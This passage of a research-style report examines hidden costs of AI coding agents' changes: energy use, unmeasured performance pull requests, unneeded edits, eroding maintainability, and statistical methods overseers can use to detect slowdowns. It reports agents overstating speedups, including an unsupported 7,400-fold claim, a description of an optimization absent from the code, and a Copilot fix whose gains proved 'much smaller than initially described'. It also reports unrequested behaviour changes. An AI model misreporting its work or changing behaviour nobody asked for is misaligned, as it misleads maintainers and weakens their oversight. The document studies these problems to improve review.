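| Nemotron-Cascade, half the output length | 4.8% | 1.3 | 26.7 |

Halving the maximum output length cut Nemotron-Cascade's energy use by more than half, but the model solved so few exercises that the energy used per solved exercise rose almost fourfold. Choosing a different model worked better. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text it produces, solved nearly as many exercises as Qwen3.5-27B with a little over a third of the energy.

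Using several agents on one task takes more energy than using one. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on five kinds of software task, including writing functions, finding security flaws and sorting log messages into templates. It compared the energy used by a single model query, one agent, two agents and four agents. On average, one agent used 1.20 times as much energy as the single query, two agents used 3.06 times as much and four agents used 6.36 times as much.

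Much of the team's average energy use comes from the log-sorting task. On that task, the team used 1.2 to 2.3 kilowatt-hours per run, depending on the machine, while the single query used less than 0.05. Without that task, the team would have used roughly four times as much energy as the single query.

The extra energy improved results little. On the function-writing task, the single query succeeded 96.8% of the time, and none of the agent setups did better. The team scored highest at finding security flaws (55.4 against 49.7 for the single query, on a scale of 0 to 100), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If a team's code is no more efficient than a single query's, it needs 6.36 times as many runs to break even, which in the example above would be 12.7 million runs instead of two million.

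These ratios don't carry over directly to an agent fixing a bug in a large codebase. The models were small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and the function-writing exercises were easy enough that reviewing agents had little to correct. A single query also can't search a codebase or run its tests, so it isn't an alternative to an agent for many repairs.

A coding agent also uses energy while it works. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent's energy use as growing with the number of calls to the model and to tools, and rates compiling and running code remotely among the tool calls that use the most energy. An agent that reruns a long test suite after every edit could therefore use a lot of energy outside the model. The paper also notes that there is no standard benchmark for agents' energy use, and that existing trackers can't follow a task spread across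 several models and machines.

An overseer who can't measure a coding agent's energy use can time its work instead. In Astekin and colleagues' experiments, energy use rose almost in proportion to running time across tasks, models and setups, so an agent that takes six times as long on the same hardware probably uses about six times the energy.

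## Do reviewers notice these costs before merging?

Reviewers seldom measure speed, memory or energy before they merge a change, even when the change is supposed to improve one of them. They are well placed to check speed when a pull request promises a speedup, because the description mentions speed and often makes a claim they could test. If they rarely check it then, they are even less likely to check it in a bug fix whose description never mentions speed.

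### How 1,262 performance fixes fared

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied what happens when coding agents submit performance fixes to public projects on GitHub. They started with the 71,677 pull requests in the AIDev dataset that six agents had opened by October 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). A text filter reduced these to 7,660, and language models kept 1,613 whose main purpose seemed to be removing an inefficiency. The researchers read all 1,613 and confirmed 1,262, from 582 projects.

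By the end of the period, 1,105 of the pull requests had closed. Of these, 625 (57%) were merged, half of them within an hour. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person running the agent, who usually merges them too. People merged 209 of their own agents' fixes, about a third of all merges, within an hour of opening them, and 97% of those fixes have no written comment from a person. Some of these people may have tested the code before opening the pull request, but nothing on the page shows it.

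Codex wrote one such fix for wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves. The fix was meant to store a spectrogram's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checks whether a stored copy matches the current audio, but it never saves the reference it needs for that check, so it recomputes the data every time. The project's owner merged the 19-line change after four minutes.

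Rejections reveal little more about what reviewers checked. In 61% of the 480 rejected pull requests, nobody gave a reason. Doubts about the performance benefit appear in 6%, and a reviewer asked for a measurement in only 13 (3%). In one of the 13, Copilot changed a graphics mod for the game Skyrim to store the results of frequent lookups. When a reviewer asked what this would save in practice, Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the pull request closed within hours.

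Reviewers can sometimes judge a speedup without measuring it. Copilot cut the time to load one module from about 170 to 13 milliseconds by postponing some imports until the program's first INIT command. The maintainer rejected the change because "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to run the postponed imports.

### What predicted a merge

The best predictor of a merge was how the project had treated earlier pull requests from agents. Evidence about the fix itself made no detectable difference.

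| Circumstance | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Project had merged up to 40% of earlier agent pull requests | 33% |
| Project had merged 40% to 91% | 57% |
| Project had merged more than 91% | 84% |
| Fix includes a performance test or benchmark | 51% |
| Fix changes functional tests only | 54% |
| Fix only adapts existing tests to the new code | 60% |
| Fix changes no tests | 58% |

Fixes that included a measurement weren't more likely to be merged either. Of the merged fixes, 15% reported one, compared with 20% of the rejected fixes, and the gap disappears among fixes by the same agent. A project's history also partly reflects individual habits, since someone who merges everything their own agent writes raises the project's past merge rate and will also merge the agent's next fix.

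Among the code's properties, only the share of deleted lines was consistently associated with merging. Deletions typically made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within projects and within each of the three most common agents. Reviewers may prefer a fix that replaces code to one that adds a new cache or helper module. That is reasonable for anyone who has to maintain the code, but it doesn't show whether the fix makes anything faster.

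In an extreme case, two pull requests proposed the same change, but only one was merged. Devin, another coding agent, proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, because the lines duplicated text in the prompt sent to a model. The only response was an automated review posted from a maintainer's account, and after eight days Devin closed the pull request for inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

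### Running the fixes again

To test whether the fixes worked, Qi and colleagues ran the code before and after 30 merged fixes and 23 rejected ones. The two experiments used different methods.

| | Merged fixes | Rejected fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen because they | Changed a test and were practical to run | Reported a measurement |
| Workloads | Three sizes, judged on the largest | One, which an AI agent constructed in 16 of 23 cases |
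| Runs of each version | 12 per size | 3 |
| Standard for success | At least 5% faster, and as fast as any number claimed | At least half of the claimed improvement |
| Met the standard | 18 | 6 |
| Faster, but not by enough | 3 | 4 |
| No clear gain, slower or broken | 9 | 13 |

Of the 30 merged fixes, 18 succeeded, but this is less impressive than it seems because 14 of the 18 had promised only an unspecified improvement, so a 5% speedup was enough. Ten of the 30 fixes claimed a specific number. Four of those reached it, three fell short, and three showed no gain or a loss.

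Of the nine merged fixes that failed, six had no effect as large as 5% and three made things worse. One of them, in a messaging library, was described as a 1.25-fold improvement but allocated about 10% more memory. The failure rate among all merged fixes could be quite different from nine in 30. The researchers could test only fixes that ran without a network, database, graphics card or user interface, and they think this favored small edits whose gains disappear easily. Even if the 30 were a random sample, nine failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

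The result also depended on the workload. Eight of the 30 fixes were slower than the original at at least one of the three sizes. In java-util, a Java library, an agent replaced a search that checks every key with a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. The new version was 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys but 9% slower with four keys, the number used in the pull request's test.

The same fix introduced a bug that the project later had to repair. Binary search works only if the list is in the expected order, and the new code failed to find a key that a program had inserted in descending order. To look for such problems, the researchers generated tests for every line the fixes had changed and ran them on the old and new versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, they found a change in behavior that the description didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different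 answer on inputs that the function was meant to handle. One fix to a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active.

The tests that came with the merged fixes could not have revealed most of this. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests ran on the old code, they also passed. That is normal for a functional test, since an optimization isn't supposed to change the results, but such a test doesn't measure speed. Only two of the 30 fixes came with a test that the old code failed for being too slow.

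A performance test can also be too lenient to catch large slowdowns. In Rsbuild, a tool that packages web applications, Copilot added a test that required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

The rejected fixes did worse, with a median speedup of only 1.02, but this experiment was a pilot with much weaker methods. Three runs can't reliably separate a small gain from noise, and five of the 13 failures were within 3% of no change. An agent-built workload may also miss the situation a fix was written for. For example, a cache looks useless if the workload never repeats a request.

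Those limits don't explain the largest failures. One database change made a query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. A fix for an add-on to Blender, a 3D graphics program, made a benchmark 57 times slower. The profile in its pull request used the same version of the code for both "before" and "after". Another pull request described an optimization that was not in the code.

Eighteen of 30 merged fixes succeeded, while only 6 of 23 rejected ones did. This difference doesn't show that maintainers recognize good fixes, because the samples, workloads and standards all differ, and Qi and colleagues warn against the comparison. Most rejections came without a reason, so there is little sign that anyone turned a fix down because its speedup was false.

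### Do people provide better evidence?

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people. Both groups come from the same set of projects and span December 2024 to June 2026, and the researchers matched them by week of submission. They excluded human pull requests with visible signs of AI help. They read the evidence each pull request reported but did not run the code.

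| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge | 5.0 hours | 19.2 hours |
| Report some evidence for the improvement | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those, rely mainly on a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those, rely mainly on reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Of those, give any performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Much of the evidence counted in the 82.3% and 80.6% is an argument that the new code should be faster. Only about 37% of all agent pull requests and 46% of all human ones rely mainly on a benchmark.

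The lower merge rate for agents doesn't show that reviewers judged their fixes to be worse. In a smaller comparison of performance fixes from projects that received both kinds, Qi and colleagues found a similar gap (40% against 79%), but the merge rates were nearly equal among fixes that a second person had approved (95% and 94%). They also looked at all kinds of pull requests in five large projects, where people often merged their own work without approval, which an agent with its own account generally can't do. When they counted only merges by someone other than the author, agents and people had about the same merge rate.

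The difference between the evidence agents and people report is shrinking. Among pull requests that reported evidence in the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of the agents' and 49.4% of the people's. A year later, the figures were 60.1% and 58.7%. An earlier pilot, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), found that agents reported evidence of any kind less often than people (45.7% against 63.6%), but this gap had closed by the later study.

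Agents may be measuring more, or they may have learned what a convincing pull request looks like, and the text alone doesn't show which. In the pilot, one agent claimed a 7,400-fold speedup without including any benchmark code. The Blender fix shows that even a real profile can compare the wrong things.

Neither agents nor people say much about the side effects of a speedup. Caching and buffering usually save time by using more memory, so Peng, Calvo and colleagues looked at 96 pull requests that used these techniques and reported a gain in running time, throughput or data access. Only 29 gave a memory figure, and memory use worsened in 17 of those and improved in 12. The other 67 gave reviewers no memory figure, even though every pull request in this analysis was backed by benchmarks or profiling. The proportions were nearly the same for agents and people.

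### Energy is harder to see

The researchers searched 1,699 pull requests for performance figures and found figures for energy or monetary cost in only eight. A reviewer will therefore almost never find out from the pull request whether a change saves energy.

*How Do Agentic AI Systems Deal With Software Energy Concerns?* (Mitul, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) examines agents' pull requests that explicitly mention energy. The researchers searched AIDev for terms such as "battery" and "power", read 1,295 candidates, and found that 216 were about energy use. In 79 of these, the agent was trying to reduce energy use, for example by removing unnecessary work or refreshing a display less often. Others added energy monitoring, changed settings or updated documentation.

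Projects accepted about 87% of the energy-related pull requests, compared with 92% of the rest, and were especially likely to reject the ones that tried to save energy. Mitul and colleagues attribute this to harm to maintainability, which they infer from those changes being larger and touching more files. Five pull requests gave up some energy efficiency for another benefit, such as accuracy or cleaner code, and projects accepted all five. Maintainers may therefore put other qualities ahead of energy efficiency, but five cases are too few to establish this.

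These high acceptance rates are probably weak evidence about review, because Codex opened 87% of the pull requests in the dataset. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, the person running Codex merged 81% of the Codex fixes that were accepted. Mitul and colleagues also didn't measure energy use. They checked the agents' techniques against earlier research and found support for 20 of the 21, but a technique that saved energy in one program may not save it in another. In Mehditabar and colleagues' experiment, only 63% of repairs for known kinds of waste saved energy reliably.

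Developers have few reasons to look more closely. In the survey by Weber and colleagues, 89 of the 134 developers said energy use was not a practical issue that influenced their projects. Asked why, 55 cited a lack of interest from management and 46 a lack of demand from customers. One developer wrote "I don't pay the bills" to explain why energy wasn't worth optimizing, which means the cost was an externality for that developer.

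Even when energy use influences developers' decisions, they seldom check it routinely. Ten of the 35 developers who answered a question about automation said they assess energy use automatically. Of the 45 for whom energy is a practical issue, 27 said they usually fix the cause of an increase once they find it, but only 11 said they document it. Developers in general probably pay less attention to energy use, because Weber and colleagues recruited in communities likely to care about performance.

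### Was review ever meant to catch this?

Reviewers aren't expected to spot a 5% slowdown by reading code. Measuring one takes repeated runs under controlled conditions, and Qi and colleagues cite research on ten Java and Go projects whose performance tests took between 11 minutes and 8.75 hours to run. Skipping these tests is sensible for an ordinary bug fix, because most of the differences between correct fixes for the same bug are well under 1%. A maintainer who timed every fix would spend a lot of time and rarely find a meaningful difference.

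The excuse is weaker when speed is the reason for the change. Without the speedup, the project gets more code to maintain and a risk of new bugs, with no benefit. Reviewers could also have caught some of the failures without measuring anything. For example, a careful reader could have noticed that wavesurfer.js never saved the value it was checking.

Human changes don't get much more scrutiny. People give performance figures about as often as agents do and mention memory just as rarely. They also get optimizations wrong. In one older study that Qi and colleagues cite, 16% of 98 JavaScript optimizations slowed the program on at least one JavaScript engine. Nobody has tested people's merged fixes the way the 30 from agents were tested, so it isn't known whose fail more often.

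Agents don't seem to have made reviewers more careless. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents, so the cause is probably a wider change in how people develop software.

The gap in review therefore existed before coding agents, which matter mainly because of how many changes they submit. In the projects that Peng, Calvo and colleagues searched, agents had opened only about 5% of pull requests up to June 2026. That figure excludes code that people wrote with AI help and submitted themselves, which receives the same kind of review.

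### Benchmarks that ask what a maintainer would merge

Some newer benchmarks grade agents by a maintainer's standards instead of by tests alone. The best known is FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, which measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change. Cognition launched version 2.0 in October 2026 and kept this as the main criterion.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the first version's tasks and grading rules, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The rules cover six areas: whether the change solves the problem, breaks nothing else, passes the project's build and style checks, includes meaningful tests, stays within scope and is readable. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives a similar list for a later version. Neither list includes running time, memory or energy.

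Speed can still count in individual tasks. Maintainers mark some rules as blockers, and a change that violates one scores zero. Lu and colleagues mention performance as a possible blocker, but each task's author decides whether to include it. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't count how many include a performance blocker.

A benchmark built on maintainers' judgment will tend to miss what maintainers miss. If they merge speedups without measuring them, whether they would merge a change is a poor test of whether the speedup is real. One of FrontierCode's existing checks, which runs the agent's new tests on the old code and requires them to fail, could help. It would have shown that Rsbuild's 100-millisecond limit was useless.

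Maintainers can also write rules about costs they know of. For example, Astropy's developers could have blocked merging any change that used pkg_resources, but only because someone had already measured the import and found it slow.

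## Do unrequested changes and small regressions build up over many edits?

If fifty merged changes each make a program 1% slower, the program ends up about 64% slower, because the slowdowns compound (1.01^50 ≈ 1.64). A reviewer would be unlikely to notice any one of them, because repeated timings of the same patch usually varied by almost 1% in Peng and colleagues' study.

Slowdowns build up like this only if most changes slow the program down. If each of fifty changes is equally likely to make a program 1% slower or 1% faster, the program will usually end up within about 7% of its original speed. If 30 changes slow it down and 20 speed it up, it ends up about 10% slower. Agents' bug fixes ran faster than the developers' about as often as they ran slower, which suggests that much of the effect cancels out. Slowdowns from a habit such as needless copying don't cancel out, and they may partly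 explain why processor use grew faster in Google's AI-heavy C++ functions.

Periodic clean-up can also stop the build-up, but it works best when one function causes most of the slowdown. If fifty changes each added a 1% slowdown in a different place, each repair removes only 1%.

### Edits the task didn't need

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested which parts of 7,660 patches were necessary. The patches came from 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, and all had passed their tasks' tests. The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

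In an example that illustrates the method, a function raises an error when it receives an empty date, but it should return nothing. An agent's patch contains four blocks: the fix, a check on the input's type, a line that writes to a log, and a renamed variable. The test fails only when the fix is removed, so the other three are unneeded.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer did. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests, 21% were program code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, program code made up 58% of the extra edits.

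In the average SWE-bench Verified patch, 11% of the agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developer's. Both averages include many patches with only one code block, which counts as needed because removing it brings the bug back. In patches with several code blocks, about a quarter of both the agents' and the developers' blocks were unneeded. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, while three Gemini Flash models left more.

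To test whether the unneeded code changed the program's behavior, the researchers had a model write short scripts that called it. They ran the scripts on the agent's patch with and without each unneeded block, and on the developer's patch. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks tested, 89% changed the program's behavior.

| Effect of the unneeded block | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Makes the program behave like the developer's version | 35.5% |
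| Makes the program behave differently from the developer's version | 44.6% |
| Changes behavior, but the comparison with the developer's version is mixed or matches neither | 8.5% |
| Changes nothing the scripts could detect | 11.5% |

The 89% therefore overstates how often agents do something unwanted. In more than a third of the blocks, the agent made part of the right fix, but the task's tests didn't check it. The 44.6% is a better estimate of unrequested changes, such as raising or suppressing an error on inputs that weren't in the bug report. That is about one such block for every four patches, or a dozen over fifty merges. Some may be improvements, since the developer's patch is only one version of what the project's developers might have wanted. Developers' own unneeded blocks changed behavior nearly as often (84%), but this method can't identify unrequested changes by developers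 because it uses their patches as the standard for correct behavior.

The scripts compared outputs, not running times, so they would miss a duplicate check that only slows the program slightly.

### Added tests

Tests are the most common thing agents add, and they can catch regressions in later edits. Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 small bugs into the agents' patched code. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the tasks' own tests. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the tasks' tests missed. SWE-bench resets the test files before grading, so the added tests don't improve the agents' scores.

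The added tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. A test that checks an unneeded block may also make that block harder to remove, because a later maintainer could take the test as a sign that someone wanted the behavior.

### Cleaning up a patch before merging

Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified while making the fix itself. Only 154 were leftovers from debugging, which would be easy to clean up. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed barely reduced the unneeded code.

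The researchers tried two other ways to remove unneeded code. First, they asked models to review finished patches and drop anything they couldn't justify. The models found 35.5% of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they dropped was needed. The second method removed every block that could be taken out with the agent's own tests and the project's regression tests still passing. It found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches stopped solving their task. It also requires a usable set of agent-written tests, which only 37% of the patches had.

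### Agents building on their own changes

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent attempts each later task twice, once on code that contains the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once on code that contains the agent's own solutions. The task, model and tests stay the same, so a consistent difference in results comes from the inherited code.

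The researchers tested five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes, and 14.0 points lower if all the earlier tasks' tests also had to pass. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop, because on the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. The drop in solved tasks grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

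The table divides the pairs by whether the code the agent had written earlier passed the earlier tasks' tests.

| Agent's earlier code | Pairs | All tests pass, starting from developers' code | All tests pass, starting from agent's code | Change in new tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |
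| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |

Nearly all of the loss comes from code that already failed earlier tests. In one sequence, Claude Code had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. The function dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, which made the hidden tests fail. On the next task, Claude Code copied the faulty step into another function and failed again. It solved that task when it started from the developers' code instead.

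Part of the 14.0-point gap comes from the scoring, because an agent that inherits a failing test must fix the fault to succeed, even though nobody asked it to and it can't see the test. Many of the failures would also be noticed in practice. At the second task, an inherited failure means the agent failed the first task, and an overseer who ran that task's tests could have rejected the change. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task. The gap therefore best describes a project that merges agents' work without running the tests that define the task.

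When the agent's earlier code passed the earlier tests, building on it was no longer detectably worse than building on the developers' code. The 95% interval runs from 0.9 points worse to 5.5 points better for success on all tests, and from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better for new tasks alone, so a small disadvantage is still possible. These tasks were also easier, since agents starting from the developers' code solved them more than twice as often as other tasks, so the result may not apply to harder ones.

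Code that passes its tests can still cause failures in later tasks. A developer and Claude Code each had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer defined the old function name *xrange* once for the whole file, while Claude Code replaced it only where the task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for two tasks in a row. By the third task, other code in the project's history also used *xrange*, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The benchmark probably overstates the harm here, because developers working on the agent's version would have hit the error as soon as they ran the new code.

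### When passing code still causes later failures

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a clearer disadvantage in agent code that passes its tests. Their method, CodeThread, takes a benchmark task and deletes the bodies of some existing functions, which an agent then rewrites. The researchers keep only versions that pass the regression tests without fixing the original bug. The agent then attempts the original task on both its own version and the human one.

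In tests of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks, agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations. The largest loss was 13.1 points. Across all 406 tasks, the average loss works out to about 5.5 points, which is outside both of SWE-Maintain's intervals for passing code.

Differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree. CodeThread's second task depends on the functions the agent has just rewritten, while 55 of SWE-Maintain's 200 later tasks don't depend on the earlier ones. CodeThread also has agents rewrite whole functions, which gives them more chances to change the code's behavior than SWE-Maintain's small edits do. The models in CodeThread are also older.

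Changed behavior seems to be part of the cause. Patel and colleagues examined cases where the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. If the rewritten code handled invalid inputs or errors differently, the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human version were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the original code raised an error. Differences in complexity and length between the two versions of the rewritten code did not predict the outcome.

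In about a fifth of the failed attempts, a model that reviewed them traced the failing test to one of these changes in input or error handling. The researchers haven't isolated a cause for most of the rest. Some of these failures may reflect the benchmark more than the code, because people wrote the later tests for the human-written version, and the tests may depend on details of how that version behaved.

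### Code that becomes more complex

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how the structure of agents' code changes as they extend it. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 steps in total. For each problem, an agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program and then adds features over several steps, with no memory of earlier sessions.

The researchers track two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a known wasteful pattern. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with more than ten independent paths. Each function's complexity is:

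complexity = number of paths × √(lines of code)

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines and 13 paths to 240 lines and 92 paths over eight steps. By this formula, the function's complexity rose from about 80 to 1,425. The final version has a separate, nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, although one shared function could have handled them all.

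Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity during 75.5%. Erosion rose in only 53% of the histories of human-written Python projects, and verbosity in 68%. This suggests that developers offset growing complexity more often than agents do. But the comparison is imperfect, because the agents were building small new programs and their basic prompt didn't ask them to tidy up.

In most of the models tested, asking for cleaner code with a prompt that listed habits to avoid lowered erosion at the start but didn't stop it from growing later. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

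Newer models still have this problem. On a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's best run passes every test on 16.3% of steps and has an erosion score of 0.56.

Real projects show a similar increase after adopting agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, using similar projects without agents to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Most of the projects that adopted agents did so between April and June 2025.

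In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI coding tools, static-analysis warnings rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 35% after they adopted coding agents. Complexity was up 21% in the month of adoption and about 49% five months later, so routine clean-up did not cancel out the increase. The estimates were almost the same in 167 projects that already used AI code editors, but the rise in warnings there was not statistically significant. Complexity in those projects was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so agents may not have caused the whole increase.

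Agarwal and colleagues recommend routine refactoring to limit the growth. That could replace one hidden problem with another, because splitting loops and extracting classes raised energy use in Wang and colleagues' test programs.

### How much could a test catch?

Most of the measured drop in later agents' performance comes from broken behavior, much of which existing tests could catch. In SWE-Maintain, about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost on new tasks come from code that already failed an earlier task's tests. Keeping those tests and running them after every change would expose the failures while they were still easy to repair. CodeThread's losses would be harder to prevent because the code had passed its regression tests. More thorough tests of invalid inputs and errors might prevent about a fifth of those failures.

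The evidence that complex structure makes later tasks fail is weaker. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests the agent passed on the next step (−0.02) and correlated only weakly with the cost of that step (0.17). Program length predicted cost better (0.50). In SWE-Maintain, agents that solved a task from both starting points used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) when they started from their own code.

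People might find complex code harder to work with than agents do. Agents attempted all the later tasks in these three benchmarks, so the results don't show how much extra work a human maintainer would face.

None of these five studies tracked the programs' running time, memory or energy use over a series of agent edits. Maquoi and colleagues did follow energy use from commit to commit, but they did not identify which changes agents wrote. It is therefore still unknown whether agents' small slowdowns add up, like the fifty in the example, or mostly cancel out.

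## How can a hidden cost be detected?

An overseer can detect a slowdown by running the old and new versions of a program on the same workload and checking whether their running times differ by more than those of two identical copies would. The same method works for memory, energy and anything else the overseer can measure. It can miss a slowdown if the workload never runs the changed code, or if there are too few runs to separate a small difference from noise.

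### Choosing attributes and a workload

The overseer first decides which attributes matter. For a library, these might be running time, memory use and import time. For a phone app, they might include energy, which can be measured with a power meter or counters such as RAPL. Instruction counts are worth recording alongside running time because they hardly change when other programs compete for the processor. But they don't reflect time spent waiting for memory, so Peng and colleagues recorded both.

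The workload has to run the code that changed. For a bug fix, the issue test does this, though some inefficiencies appear only on larger inputs. Meta instead tests changes before release by recording a sample of real users' requests and replaying them to the old and new versions (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *ServiceLab*).

Meta's largest platform, FrontFaaS, receives thousands of code changes every working day, too many to test all of them. For each change, ServiceLab finds the modified functions and looks up how much processor time they use in production. It tests the change only if their total use is high enough, and it replays only the kinds of request that the change affects.

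TDAD, a tool for coding agents (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026), makes a similar selection among correctness tests. It analyzes a Python project's code to work out which tests depend on which source files, directly or through other functions. The agent receives this map as a text file and looks up which tests to run before it submits a patch. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a small model, the share of regression tests that the patches broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. When the agent was instead told to write tests first, without the map, the share rose to 9.94%.

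Two tasks account for nearly all of the improvement. Without the map, one Astropy patch broke all 322 of its regression tests and another broke all 80. With the map, the agent broke only 12 tests on the first task and produced no patch for the second. If both tasks are left out, the rates are 1.8% without the map and 1.7% with it. The share of patches that broke at least one test was 30.2% without the map and 33.3% with it. A map like this could also help an agent choose which speed tests to run, but Alonso and colleagues tested only correctness.

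### Running the two versions

Other programs on the same machine can slow down either version. Peng and colleagues gave each task four processor cores that no other program could use, capped its memory and turned off swapping to disk. For each round, they started a fresh process and ran the test several times to warm up before the counting began.

Runs of the old and new versions should alternate. If all the old version's runs come first and the machine then heats up and slows down, the new version will look slower than it is. Peng and colleagues describe finishing one patch's five rounds before starting the next, so such drift could have affected their running times, although it would hardly affect instruction counts.

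ServiceLab avoids drift by sending the same requests to both versions at the same time, on separate machines. The machines must have the same server type, processor generation, operating-system kernel and data-center region, with the processor's automatic speed boost turned off. In Chow and colleagues' tests, results typically varied by 5.7% across machines with matching hardware and kernels, about the same as the 5.9% across repeated runs on one machine.

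The overseer finds the noise floor by comparing the old version with an identical copy of itself, which engineers call an A/A test. ServiceLab runs A/A tests regularly. For about half of its services, it flags a change only if the difference is larger than those tests normally produced over the previous two weeks.

ServiceLab adds an artificial slowdown to one of two identical copies to check that its statistics would detect a real one. An overseer can use the same method to check whether a workload runs the changed function. If a deliberate delay in that function doesn't affect the result, the workload probably doesn't reach it.

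### Is the difference real?

Welch's t-test compares the difference between two averages with the noise in the measurements:

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average running times of the old and new versions, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations from run to run, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The further t is from zero, the smaller the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the versions were equally fast. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Unlike Student's t-test, Welch's t-test doesn't assume that both versions' running times vary equally, which is useful because a patch can change the variation as well as the speed.

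Suppose the old version averages 10.0 seconds and the new one 10.1 seconds, with five runs of each. The table shows the result on a quiet machine and a noisy one, along with the spread between the two averages, calculated using Peng and colleagues' formula.

| Machine | Standard deviation of runs | Spread | p | 95% interval for the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.05 s | 0.7% | 0.013 | 0.3% to 1.7% |
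| Noisy | 0.30 s | 0.7% | 0.61 | −3.4% to 5.4% |

The spread uses only the averages, so it is the same on both machines and can't show whether the slowdown is real. This can cause two kinds of mistake, and Peng and colleagues found both. On xarray-9682, the task whose five patches split into two groups by strategy, the spread in instruction count was only 0.075%, but a version of Welch's test for more than two groups gave p = 0.002. All six pairs of patches with different strategies differed significantly, and none of the four pairs with the same strategy did. On another task, the spread was large but came entirely from randomness in the test, and Welch's test correctly showed no significant difference.

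A detectable difference may still be too small to matter. A 0.075% slowdown adds 7.5 milliseconds to a ten-second run, which almost no xarray user would notice. But on FrontFaaS, which runs on more than half a million machines, a 0.01% slowdown takes up more than 50 of them. The overseer should decide in advance how large a slowdown is worth acting on and compare the whole interval with that limit.

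If the limit is a 2% slowdown, the overseer can accept the patch based on the quiet machine's result, even though the slowdown is statistically significant. The noisy machine's result isn't significant, but it is consistent with a slowdown of up to 5.4%, so the overseer needs more runs.

### How many runs are enough?

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule simple enough to memorize:

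runs per version = 16 × (noise / effect)²

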